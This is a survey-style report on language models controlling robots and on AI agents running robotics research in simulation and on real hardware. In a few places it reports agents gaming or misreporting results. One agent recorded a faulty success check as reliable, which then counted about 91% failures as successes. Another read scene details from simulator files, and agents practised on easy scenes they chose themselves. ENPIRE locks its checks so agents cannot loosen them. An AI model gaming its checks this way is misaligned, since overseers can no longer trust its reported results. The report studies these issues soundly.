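Berman and colleagues made three new tasks that the policy, MolmoAct, never completed alone, so a supervisor couldn't lower its success rate. Several language models helped it succeed in some attempts, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The older Claude models followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on familiar ones, which suggests that they couldn't tell when it was wrong. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

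A supervisor is therefore most useful in situations the robot's training didn't cover. This could help a research team extend a policy to new tasks, since every attempt the supervisor rescues also gives the team a recording of how to do something the policy previously couldn't.

### How much people build around the model

Liang and colleagues' 2022 system depended on motion commands that people had written in advance. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much newer models depend on such commands. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, and varied the commands available. In the easiest version, the model could call ready-made functions for whole steps. In the hardest, it had only basic tools, such as those for outlining an object in an image or calculating joint angles, with no examples of how to use them. Average success fell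 as the commands became more basic.

Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote their own programs with the same tools. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that rate on its first try. But the comparison favored the people, because they could test and debug their programs first.

Fu and colleagues then built an agent that could retry too. After each attempt, a vision model described in words what had changed in the scene. Several copies of the agent wrote candidate programs in parallel, and another combined the best parts. The agent could also reuse nine helper functions that the team had collected, with a model's help, from working programs. With only the basic tools and no additional training, this agent matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. Much of the apparent gap between models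 and experts had come from giving the models only one attempt.

The models did worse when given raw camera images than when given only the text output of their programs. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because training data rarely pairs code with pictures of a robot running it. Newer models may have less trouble with images. Berman and colleagues found that older Claude models did better with a written description of the scene than with the image, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description.

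Removing the need to see makes a bigger difference. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave an unmodified Claude agent the exact position of every object in a simulator and let it rewrite its program until the program worked or the agent gave up. Using Opus 4.5, the agent solved 84.9% of 120 tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that Berman and colleagues adapted for their kitchen tests. This isn't directly comparable with Berman and colleagues' 5.5%, because Tsui and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Still, the gap suggests that these models could already plan the movements and mostly lacked good enough vision and feedback.

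An exception was inserting a peg, which the agent failed at every time in a separate set of tasks, even with exact positions. Pin-insertion policies trained with reinforcement learning adjust the hand continually as it makes contact, and a program that specifies the movements in advance can't easily replace those adjustments.

Predefined movements can also limit a good model. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. When the model chose movements based on camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it had to pick from a list of predefined movements described in text, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. A short list of sensible options helps a weak model, but the list may not include the right movement for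 a given scene.

### Results since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The following week, one of its robotics employees posted a video of the model using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, improving over five attempts. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the model also briefly took first place on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialized robotics models. Earlier language models had mostly given instructions to a policy that handled the movement.

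A painting can look good despite long pauses and small errors, so tests with a clear pass or fail are more informative. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* profiles a two-person company founded in 2026 that tests models on real robots. The company had already found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with a pair of robot arms, sometimes better than MolmoAct2, a newer version of the VLA that Berman and colleagues used. 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026) gives Robocurve's figures for GPT-6 Astra, shown in the table below.

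Three larger tests followed in November. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index and discusses RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model got five practice runs per task, followed by ten scored runs in new rooms, and could carry over only its notes and code.

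| Test | Robot | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, red block into a bowl | Real | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Robocurve, puzzle piece into its slot | Real | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Ember-0, 16 two-armed tasks | Real | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| Ember-0, same tasks two months later | Real | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks | Real | Best language model | About 1 in 10 |
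| Artificial Analysis, ten humanoid tasks | Simulated | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 |

The doubling on Ember-0 is probably the best evidence of fast progress, because XDOF used the same tasks on real hardware both times. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, and no model had managed either before. XDOF had recorded 143 failed attempts at the T-shirt task. XDOF now expects models to reach the maximum score on the test soon.

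Performance is still very uneven. In the humanoid test, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run, and most models usually played a full tune on a toy piano. They did much worse at the chores people usually imagine a household robot doing. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

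Specialized policies also keep an advantage in some kinds of movement. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which general models beat robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. However, all four general models lost to one specialized policy on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, which looks like a lack of physical common sense. Once the testers told the model to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

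Cost and speed limit practical use. According to Playground, the best language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing for each of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks it completes. Simple tasks are much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) puts Robocurve's cost per run at $0.94 for GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1. If the GPT-6 Astra cost is the same for both of Robocurve's tasks in the table, a successful recording costs about $1 for the block and $9.40 for the puzzle piece, excluding the robot and anyone looking after it. A research team might pay that for recordings to train a faster policy, even if it is too expensive for a factory.

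### How quickly the ability could spread

Isola argues that cloud models matter mainly because they could spread robotic ability quickly. Most robot intelligence now runs on the robot itself and is adapted to each type of machine, so a company that wants a smarter robot has to take on a substantial engineering project. A cloud model would only need access to the robot's sensors and motor commands, so a better model could improve every connected robot at once. It might also control a car as easily as a factory arm.

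Isola accepts that dedicated systems still perform far better, and doesn't claim that such robots would be the best at any particular job. But Isola sees signs that the old objections are weakening, and cites work by Anthropic and Robocurve and a demonstration by Waddle Labs, which is developing agents that control robots. A demonstration shows that a system can work, but gives little idea of how often it works unless failures are also counted.

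Isola suspects that the two main drawbacks of cloud control, delay and unreliability, can be overcome. Part of the delay comes from the internet connection, and reliability matters most where a mistake could injure someone. Isola also notes that the connection could be hacked, since a robot that accepts commands from a cloud model might also accept them from an attacker.

Others doubt that cloud control suits industry. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that factories can't accept the delays and connection failures of a model in a distant data center. O'Shei also cites Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, who notes that companies working on factory floors collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. Williams quotes Zeyu Shen, a Princeton PhD student, who thinks models like Astra are too slow to react to sudden changes. Such models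 are also too large to run on board, so robots would probably still need a small local model in case the connection drops.

Despite these objections, Isola's argument could still hold in laboratories, where a dropped connection usually causes only a failed trial. A research group could switch to a new model on the day of its release and use its existing arms to collect better recordings that afternoon. A factory would need to test the same update for safety first, and a robot that takes half an hour per task would be too slow to be useful there.

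### Whether general scaling produced the gains

Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress between the two phases of Project Fetch to general scaling rather than a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics. That fits "scaling alone" in the sense of "no special effort". The evidence for the newest models is less clear.

Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that were better at coding were usually better with robots too (the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings), as one would expect if robot skill came with general ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher. In this index, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Also accounting for a measure of general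 intelligence hardly changed the result.

Playground believes the companies have been training these models specifically for robot use, though it acknowledges public results can't settle the matter. Another possible explanation is better spatial reasoning. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as a model for operating computers and building 3D designs, and practice at those tasks could help with robots. Coding benchmarks would largely fail to measure this kind of improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, also recent releases, stayed close to the trend, so whatever raised the leaders above it did not have the same effect on every new model.

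OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in November and moved the researchers to its core research and applied groups, according to a Fortune report cited by O’Shei. That could mean OpenAI expects general models to learn robotics without help, or that it now wants robotics specialists working on the general models.

A clean test would compare the same model with and without training on robot data. Fu and colleagues did something similar with a small open model, which they trained on three simulated tasks for 50 rounds each. Its success rate at stacking cubes with a real arm rose from 12% to 76%, compared with 84% for a program written by a human expert. The training covered the same kinds of task as the test, so the result doesn't show that the model became better with robots in general. But it suggests that if scaling alone falls short on a particular task, a little targeted training may make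 up much of the difference.

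## Experiments in which AI agents do robotics research in simulation

In 2023, a system called Eureka used a language model to write and repeatedly improve reward functions, the code that scores a robot's attempts during reinforcement learning. DrEureka extended this in 2024 by also using the model to set how widely the simulated physics varied, so that the trained policy would still work on a real robot.

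*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools like these each automate one step. People still have to set up the simulator, start the training runs and work out what went wrong. In newer systems, an agent carries out most of that cycle.

### How RoboCoach develops a policy

Lei and colleagues built a system called RoboCoach, which gives an agent a terminal, a code editor and a written description of the task. The description includes the goal, the computing budget and the files that the agent may not change. The agent then repeats five steps:

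1. **Write.** A coding agent edits the training code.
2. **Check.** A trial run of ten attempts catches crashes before they waste training time.
3. **Train.** The agent follows the reward and success rate to see whether the policy is still learning.
4. **Watch.** The trained policy tries the task, and a vision model describes the video in words. It might report that the arm moved jerkily and knocked the object aside.
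5. **Choose.** A second agent reads the results and decides whether to continue from the latest version, return to the best earlier one or start again.

The benchmark has 32 tasks in four widely used simulators, such as pushing a cube, opening a drawer and threading a nut onto a rod. The agent improves working code on 21 tasks and fills in a code skeleton on the other 11. Each finished policy gets 100 tries at its task. Lei and colleagues tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, though newer models have since overtaken them. They compared the full loop with a single attempt at writing the code and with an "expert reference", the training code that comes with each simulator.

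| Mean success rate | Single attempt | Full loop | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 0.391 | 0.730 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The second row is slightly biased upward, because Lei and colleagues picked Gemini 3.0 Pro for having the highest average with the full loop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.577 in a single attempt, nearly matching the reference. Crashed runs counted as zero, so some of the improvement came from getting the code to work.

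To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Lei and colleagues removed them one at a time on four two-armed tasks. The complete system averaged 0.61 with Claude Opus 4.5. Removing error messages and other text output lowered the average to 0.50, and removing the option of returning to an earlier version lowered it to 0.52. Removing the videos or the training curves lowered it by only 0.04 or 0.05, which could be chance with 100 attempts per task. It is a little surprising that the videos added so little, since they are the agent's only view of what the robot did.

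The software around the model made a bigger difference on a larger set of 45 tasks. Using GPT-5.2, RoboCoach averaged 0.59, while three other agent systems with the same model averaged between 0.08 and 0.38.

### How strong the expert reference is

The agents scored 0.730 against a reference score of 0.602, which came from running the simulator developers' own code as supplied. That code never succeeded at inserting a peg, and it lifted a peg upright in only 12% of attempts. Six of the seven models solved the lifting task perfectly with their first piece of code. A competent researcher who saw a 12% success rate would have kept working, so the higher score doesn't show that the agents beat robotics experts.

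A few tasks like these produce most of the gap. The reference scores 0.00 at inserting a peg, 0.12 at lifting a peg and 0.43 at pulling a cube. Lifting a peg and pulling a cube each appear twice in the benchmark, once with working code and once with a skeleton, so the three tasks account for five entries. Without those entries, the seven models average about 0.69 and the reference 0.67. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, still leads the reference with 0.79. All seven models scored below the reference at pushing a T-shaped block into position.

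Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the reference isn't an upper limit on human ability. A better test would give a robotics engineer the same code, chips and number of attempts, and record how long they took. The current benchmark is good evidence that agents can turn mediocre training code into good training code, a routine part of a robotics researcher's job.

The real-robot tests used a more demanding comparison, because people prepared the competing setup for the same tasks and computing budget. Across four tasks in two laboratories, RoboCoach's policies averaged 0.68 and the human setups averaged 0.51. In total, RoboCoach's policies succeeded in 42 of 56 attempts and the human setups in 32 of 56, which is borderline evidence of a difference. At moving a banana to a plate, RoboCoach had only one more success.

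RoboCoach also received videos from the real robots while improving these policies, and two of the four tasks used no simulated training data. The tests are therefore better evidence that an agent can tune a policy than that skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots.

### Longer projects

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a longer project from March 2026. Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a workstation with four graphics chips, trying to teach a simulated robot dog to cross rough ground at a commanded speed. A person set broad goals, such as tuning two training methods. Claude read the logs, formed hypotheses, changed the code, launched the runs and stopped those that failed.

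Much of the effort went into fixing a fault that kept freezing the simulator. Claude tried simulating fewer robot dogs, which delayed the freezes but didn't prevent them. It then tested different kinds of terrain separately and traced the problem to boxes and stairs. Smoother terrain let the first long runs finish, although some later ones still froze. This was good debugging, but the change in terrain also made the task easier, because the dog no longer had to climb stairs.

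Claude also copied four reward terms from public code, including one for moving diagonally opposite legs together, and tuned how much each counted. The error in the dog's speed fell from 0.38 in the third round of experiments to 0.263 in the twelfth. Two more rounds brought no improvement. One of the later changes raised the total reward to a new high but increased the speed error, so an agent that looked only at the reward would have kept it. Khandelwal and Gupta had no human-led project to compare this with, and they report no test on a physical robot dog.

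HARBOR automates more of the preparation. Given a description of the task, its agents install the simulator, build the scene, write the reward, and train and tune the policy, testing after each stage. Li and colleagues say that practitioners often spend days or weeks on a new setup. For a simple cube-pushing task, HARBOR took 44 minutes and cost $71. The same language model without HARBOR's structure took 186 minutes, cost $182, and failed far more often.

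HARBOR also keeps notes on what worked. On the hardest task, stacking three cubes, these notes cut the time needed to redesign the reward from four hours to 30 minutes. Eureka, given the same language model and time limit, never stacked the cubes, but Li and colleagues attribute HARBOR's success on this task to human-written advice on rewarding a long task in stages.

They then ran the policies on real robots, with ten attempts per task. Each cell gives the success rate in simulation, followed by the rate on the real robot:

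| Simulator used for training | Stack cubes | Put a cube in a drawer | Lift a box with two arms | Grasp with a robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacLab | 89% → 50% | 94% → 60% | 100% → 80% | 97% → 90% |
| ManiSkill | 94% → 60% | 65% → 40% | 100% → 80% | 93% → 70% |
| Genesis | 94% → 60% | 78% → 40% | 94% → 80% | 97% → 70% |
| MJLab | 22% → 10% | 12% → 0% | 100% → 20% | 0% → 0% |

Nearly every policy did worse on the real robot than in simulation, and the size of the drop was sometimes hard to predict from the simulated score. The ManiSkill and MJLab policies both lifted the simulated box every time, but the ManiSkill policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts and the MJLab policy in only two. Li and colleagues attribute most of the trouble with MJLab to the agents not finding physics settings that kept the robot stable.

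Even these results required human help. People recorded the real robots' movements so that HARBOR could adjust the simulated physics to match, gave feedback on how widely to vary the physics, and connected the finished policies to the robots.

### Improving policies that already exist

Agents can also speed up policies that people have already trained. A world action model is a robot policy built on a video generator, and it predicts both what the cameras will see and how the robot should move. Such models are large and slow. In *WAMJET*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tools for measuring where the time went and guidance on making the models faster. GPT-6 Astra cut one model's response time from 5.3 seconds to 0.53, a speed-up of 9.95 times. The other three models in that test became 1.6 to 2.9 times faster.

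The original code for the first model was probably inefficient, since GPT-6 Astra made it 5.5 times faster even without WAMJET. But another model that its developers had already optimized still became 2.7 times faster. Chen and colleagues call these speed-ups lossless, and success rates in simulation barely changed. But they usually turned off the check for small numerical differences because it made the agents too cautious.

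Better language models should speed up this kind of robotics research the most. The agent can measure response time without a robot, and a faster policy can react sooner when something slips.

In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) let GPT-6 Astra overwrite some of the billions of numbers that determine a VLA's behavior, without further training. The VLA could turn on a stove when the instruction used familiar words, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate. GPT-6 Astra found words that the VLA misread and moved their numerical representations closer to those of words it handled well, such as "stove".

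In the best of three sessions, success on reworded instructions in simulation rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit fixed 48 failures and caused four new ones. The robot learned no new movements, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether simply rewriting the instruction would have worked as well. In 13 further sessions on other problems, such as changed camera positions or recovery from mistakes, GPT-6 Astra rejected its own edit 12 times. The one edit it kept made no significant difference.

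Small gains like these need careful checking. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), a second study of weight editing, found that rerunning an unchanged policy reversed about a third of paired outcomes. Such noise can't explain the repaired instructions, though, because none of the 430 instructions without an edited word changed outcome in the same test.

### Saved time and new methods

All these systems can save researchers time, but none clearly produced a new method. In one run that Lei and colleagues describe in detail, RoboCoach enlarged the network, varied the training images and fixed errors in the validation code, all of which are standard practice. The robot dog's new reward terms came from other people's code, and WAMJET's agents combined known ways to make models run faster.

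Weight editing comes closest to being new. In three separate sessions, AI agents found the same kind of repair without a list of synonyms. But human researchers had already proposed letting a language model edit another network's weights, and machine translation researchers have long adjusted words' numerical representations to match their meanings.

The results are consistent with TasteVal, where models also relied on known methods. But the results are weak evidence that models can't invent methods, because the agents had fixed tasks and could raise their scores with standard techniques. The saved time could also lead to new methods indirectly, because researchers who can set up a task in an afternoon instead of two weeks can test many more of their own ideas.

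### What simulation can replace

Simulation is central to the research route because it replaces a physical step with computation. Li and colleagues tested HARBOR's policies in simulation 4,096 times for each of five training runs, but only ten times on a real robot. A laboratory can also shorten the computing time by using more chips.

That computing time can still be substantial. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of Eurekaverse, in which a language model designs training environments for robots. The language model costs about $15 per run, but training policies in those environments takes about 24 hours on eight graphics chips.

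A bigger problem is that simulators can be inaccurate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that conventional simulators simulate soft objects and tasks involving a lot of contact poorly. They calculate motion from equations, which works well for a leg swinging through the air but less well for friction. A towel is also hard to simulate because it can fold in far more ways than a block can move. An agent working only in simulation should therefore make more progress on walking or pushing blocks than on folding laundry or plugging in cables.

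Agents could help improve the simulators, but they would need real measurements to know whether a change made the simulated physics more accurate. The survey by Li, Luo and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes a simulated test also works on a robot. ENPIRE and SEAR avoid this problem by letting agents experiment on real robots, though the agents then have to wait for the robots.

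### Learned world models as test beds

Another approach is to learn the simulator from recordings. A network called a world model can predict what a robot's cameras will see after each movement. A policy can then act inside the predicted video, choosing each movement based on the latest predicted image.

In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on about 95,000 recordings of a robot arm, including some 19,000 failed attempts. They ran three policies on a real arm and in the world model, starting from the same images, and had people judge the outcomes. Results in the world model closely matched those on the real arm for how well each policy followed instructions. The model predicted task completion less reliably and tended to underestimate success. It had difficulty simulating collisions, sliding objects and rotation, and it sometimes failed to reproduce the real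 robot's retries after a failure.

Ctrl-World was accurate enough to be useful for training. Guo and colleagues used it to generate 400 imagined attempts per task, and people picked out 25 to 50 successful ones. Training a policy on these raised its success with unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%. Most of that gain probably came from interpreting the task correctly. Guo and colleagues don't expect the model to be accurate enough to improve the robot's basic handling of objects on tasks it has already learned. A learned simulator must also first be trained on many real recordings, so it only partly relieves the shortage of robot data.

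Other world models have similar trouble with contact. In *RoboWorld* (2026), scenes were usually stable until the robot touched an object, which could then fall apart or change shape. Errors in a world model can also make an unfamiliar policy look better than it is. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its model overrated unfamiliar actions and underrated familiar ones.

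Replacing the human judges with AI introduces more errors. RoboWorld's automated judge was more lenient than people. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a test of 13 automated judges in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Some newer models better predict overall success rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared its predicted success rates with those from a conventional simulator across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.937, and the rates differed by about 7 percentage points on average. This is promising, but the conventional simulator may itself be wrong about a real robot.

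Even a 7-point error can mislead an agent that tests many policies. Suppose an agent produces 100 policies that each actually succeed half the time. If the errors are random and average 7 points, the policy with the highest score will typically appear to succeed about 72% of the time. The agent would seem to have made a large improvement when it had made none. Training inside the world model can make this worse because the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns. Testing the few highest-scoring policies on a real robot would expose the error, but would take some robot time.

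A world model can also predict a policy's success rate correctly but get the reasons for its failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could reproduce the way policies fail. In one example, a robot collecting laundry dropped the cloth, but the world model showed it trying to pick up the basket. On one set of simulated tasks, the models' estimates of how often policies failed through bad planning or clumsy execution were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. When a small change to the scene sharply changed a policy's success rate, the models underestimated the effect 95% of the time.

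This matters for systems like RoboCoach, which use videos to decide what to change next. A person who saw the robot drop the cloth would work on its grip, but an agent that saw only the world model's video would try to improve how the policy chooses objects, and the robot would keep dropping the cloth.

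## Experiments in which AI agents do research on real robots

In simulation, an agent can start a new test as soon as the last one ends. With a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, judge whether it succeeded and keep the arm from breaking anything. In 2026, several groups tried to have the agent do these jobs too. Their results include some direct measurements of how much the physical steps slow the research.

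### How ENPIRE takes people out of each trial

In ENPIRE, Xiao and colleagues split the work into a stage where people help and a stage where the agents work alone. The name comes from four modules:

- **Environment (EN):** code that resets the scene, checks for success and keeps the robot within safe limits.
- **Policy improvement (PI):** the agent reads papers, forms a hypothesis and edits the training code.
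- **Rollout (R):** the robot runs the policy and records video, movements and results.
- **Evolution (E):** agents on several robots compare results and copy each other's best changes.

People help only with building the environment. For the success check, they record a few minutes of good and bad outcomes and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. An agent then writes and tunes the check. To tell whether a zip tie is fastened, for example, the agent's code uses two cameras to detect whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view can mislead. The check takes under 150 milliseconds.

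The agent also writes the reset routine. In a task where the robot seats a graphics processor on a motherboard, the routine finds the processor, grips it while monitoring motor torque for signs of slipping, pulls it out and carries it back to a starting position. If the arm leaves its safe region, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. Grip force is capped, so a misaligned part usually causes a harmless stall.

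Once this code is finished, the agents can use it but can't change it. Otherwise the easiest way to raise the success rate might be to loosen the success check.

The reset also makes the learning problem smaller by putting the arm at the start of the hardest phase. For example, if the arm starts with a pin held above its hole, the policy only has to learn the insertion. This is a sensible use of robot time, but it means conventional code does the rest of the job.

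In the second stage, each agent got a short instruction to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts. On the pin task, agents tried imitation, reinforcement learning and mixtures of the two. They logged at least 76 ideas, a few of which produced most of the progress. The biggest recorded gain, 10.8 percentage points, came from penalizing the policy for straying too far from the demonstrations. Tuning the batch size added 0.9 points. These techniques are standard, as in the simulation studies, but the agents found a working combination without a person choosing the experiments.

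Agents could also pass on what they had learned. After the pin task, they wrote a summary of what had worked. Agents starting the graphics processor task received this summary, but none of the earlier data or trained policies, and reached a high success rate.

### What the 99% success rate means

Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on three real tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), putting pins into a pin box and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counts as a success if the robot finishes within eight retries. If every try were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 40% of tries would reach 99% with eight retries. The robot's tries aren't independent, because it can react to what went wrong, so we can't infer the real single-try rate from this calculation. Still, 99% is compatible with many misses, which may be fine for organizing pins but would be a problem if a miss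 broke the part.

Results in simulation poorly predicted which agents would succeed on a real robot. Xiao and colleagues tested three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. The agents first had to solve Push-T by writing and revising a control program, without training a neural network. All three solved it in simulation, the faster two reaching 95% success in about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real robot.

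A simulated block slides the same way every time, but real friction varies, so an agent can't easily tell whether its last edit helped. In later tasks, Xiao and colleagues encouraged agents to combine programs with trained networks, which seems to have worked better. The agents in this test are now several model generations old.

A smaller experiment on an easier version of Push-T tested how much the agent needs to see. Codex solved the task fastest when it could look at images directly, more slowly when it had no access to images, and most slowly when it had to ask a separate vision model to describe them. The logs apparently contained enough information to diagnose many failures. Similarly, removing the videos had made little difference to RoboCoach.

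### What eight robots bought

To see whether more robots would speed up the research, Xiao and colleagues built eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own agent. The agents shared code through Git, a tool for tracking and merging changes. Each agent tested its own ideas and could copy changes that had worked at other stations.

| Task | One station | Eight stations | Speed-up | Total station time |
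|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 2.5 times | 5 hours → 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | About 2.3 times | 1.5 hours → 5.3 hours |

With eight times the equipment, the research went a little over twice as fast but used more than three times as much station time to reach the same result. Amdahl's law then implies that extra stations could share roughly two thirds of the work, so even an unlimited number would give only about a threefold speed-up. This is a rough estimate from two tasks, and luck affects the results, since one agent may happen to find the right idea early.

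The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code, fixed bugs or waited for the language model to respond, so the robots were not the only limit on the pace of the research. In larger teams, agents spent more of their time summarizing what the others had done, and each robot was in use for a smaller share of the time as a result.

Language-model use also grew faster than the fleet. Xiao and colleagues measured it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. Since eight agents took a bit under half as long as one agent on the pin task, they must have used more than three times as many tokens in total.

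The robots were often idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, so a faster language model could have finished the work sooner with the same robots. It would have made little difference if the robots had been busy all the time.

Running fewer real trials also saves robot time. *SimEX* (2026) points out that systems like ENPIRE depend on carefully engineered resets, success checks and safety monitoring. In SimEX, the agent does most of its experiments in simulation before moving to a physical robot.

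### Telling learning from repeated attempts

A rising success rate doesn't prove that an agent is learning. If it keeps trying and saves its best result, that result will tend to improve even if each attempt is no better than the last. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of controls for this problem and tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five real ones.

In most of the simulated runs, an agent had an hour or two to write a program for a task. It could also save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. The controls were:

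- **Restarts.** Three fresh attempts, each with a third of the time, competed against one long session.
- **No library.** The same agent did the same tasks without anything saved from earlier ones.
- **A sealed judge.** A separate program tested the final policy from starting positions the agent had never seen.
- **Repeats.** Most simulated conditions ran three times, to show how much depended on luck.

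Long sessions helped only when a model was slow to get its first success. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol typically succeeded after 21 minutes, and three 40-minute attempts did slightly better than one two-hour session. Kimi-k3 typically needed 88 minutes. It scored 30.1% with one two-hour session but 6.4% with three 40-minute attempts, because most of the shorter attempts ended before it had submitted anything.

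The library helped most when a model was already fairly good at the tasks, adding an average of 12 percentage points where the model scored between 30% and 80% without it. The average gain was only 3 points below that range, where models saved little worth reusing, and 0.9 points above it, where they had little room to improve.

The contents of the library mattered too. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 had written. A laboratory could therefore give a new model the library that an older one had written, without repeating the trials.

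Agents also saved mistakes and reused them. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a success check based on 16 attempts and recorded it as reliable. The check then marked 699 later attempts as successful, but about 91% of them had failed. The agent stopped as soon as the check reported success, so it usually didn't retry after these failures. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Having people assess the check at the start, as ENPIRE does, looks well worth the effort.

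None of this shows that an agent gets better at improving robots, which a self-sustaining feedback loop would need. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested for this in a simulated robot agent. The agent improved from task to task, but it kept only one change to its own improvement process, and that change gave no clear advantage over repeated runs. Li and colleagues report that a survey by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), found no robotics work that had demonstrated a better improvement process with independent verification.

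### What carries over to new tasks

Wang and colleagues also measured how well skills transferred beyond the task the agent had practiced. With Opus 5, programs succeeded 87.8% of the time from new starting positions. This fell to 59.7% when the scene or the robot's hardware changed, 33.3% on new tasks in the same simulator and 28.7% on new tasks in a different simulator. In the last two tests, the agent also practiced without knowing the task or having a judge, so the differences in task and simulator don't explain the whole drop.

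General routines for gripping and moving carried over best. Opus 5 wrote one routine for pinching the rim of a bowl that was too wide for the gripper, and 66 later programs used it. Complete solutions to particular tasks were rarely useful again.

The agents could also train a VLA on recordings of their own successful programs. When the testers moved the camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9% because the programs still calculated locations from its old position. The VLAs still succeeded 69% of the time. The programs did well with other hardware faults, such as worn gripper pads, because they located the object again before each movement.

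These VLAs needed a lot of data. On the hardest set of tasks, they averaged 20.8% on tasks for which the agent had collected fewer than 50 successful recordings and 94.0% on those for which it had at least 300. Easier tasks produce more successes, so more recordings wouldn't close the whole gap. But the agents that spent extra time collecting data gained about four times as much as those that retrained on the data they had.

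Simulation also offered shortcuts that don't exist on a real robot. In 1,533 of 1,743 runs on the hardest tasks, Opus 5 read details of the scene from the simulator's files. Wang and colleagues allowed this, but a real robot has to use its cameras and hands to find out an object's shape.

### Practice on a real robot

For the real-robot tests, each agent had two robot arms and up to 12 hours to practice each of five tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, Push-T, standing a paper cup upright, stacking blocks, and spelling "SEAR" with lettered cubes. The agent also had to learn to undo each task, for example by taking the banana out of the bowl. Practice ended early after ten successes in a row, except in block stacking. An operator then set up new scenes to test the finished policy.

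Most agents did much worse on the operator's new scenes than their practice results suggested. Six practice runs ended with ten straight successes, but only one of the resulting policies succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on just four each.

The agents had practiced on scenes they set up themselves, which tended to be easy. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 Push-T practice scenes required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10. Claude Fable 5.1 scrambled the letters between attempts but never left one far from both arms, so it never had to learn to reach a distant letter.

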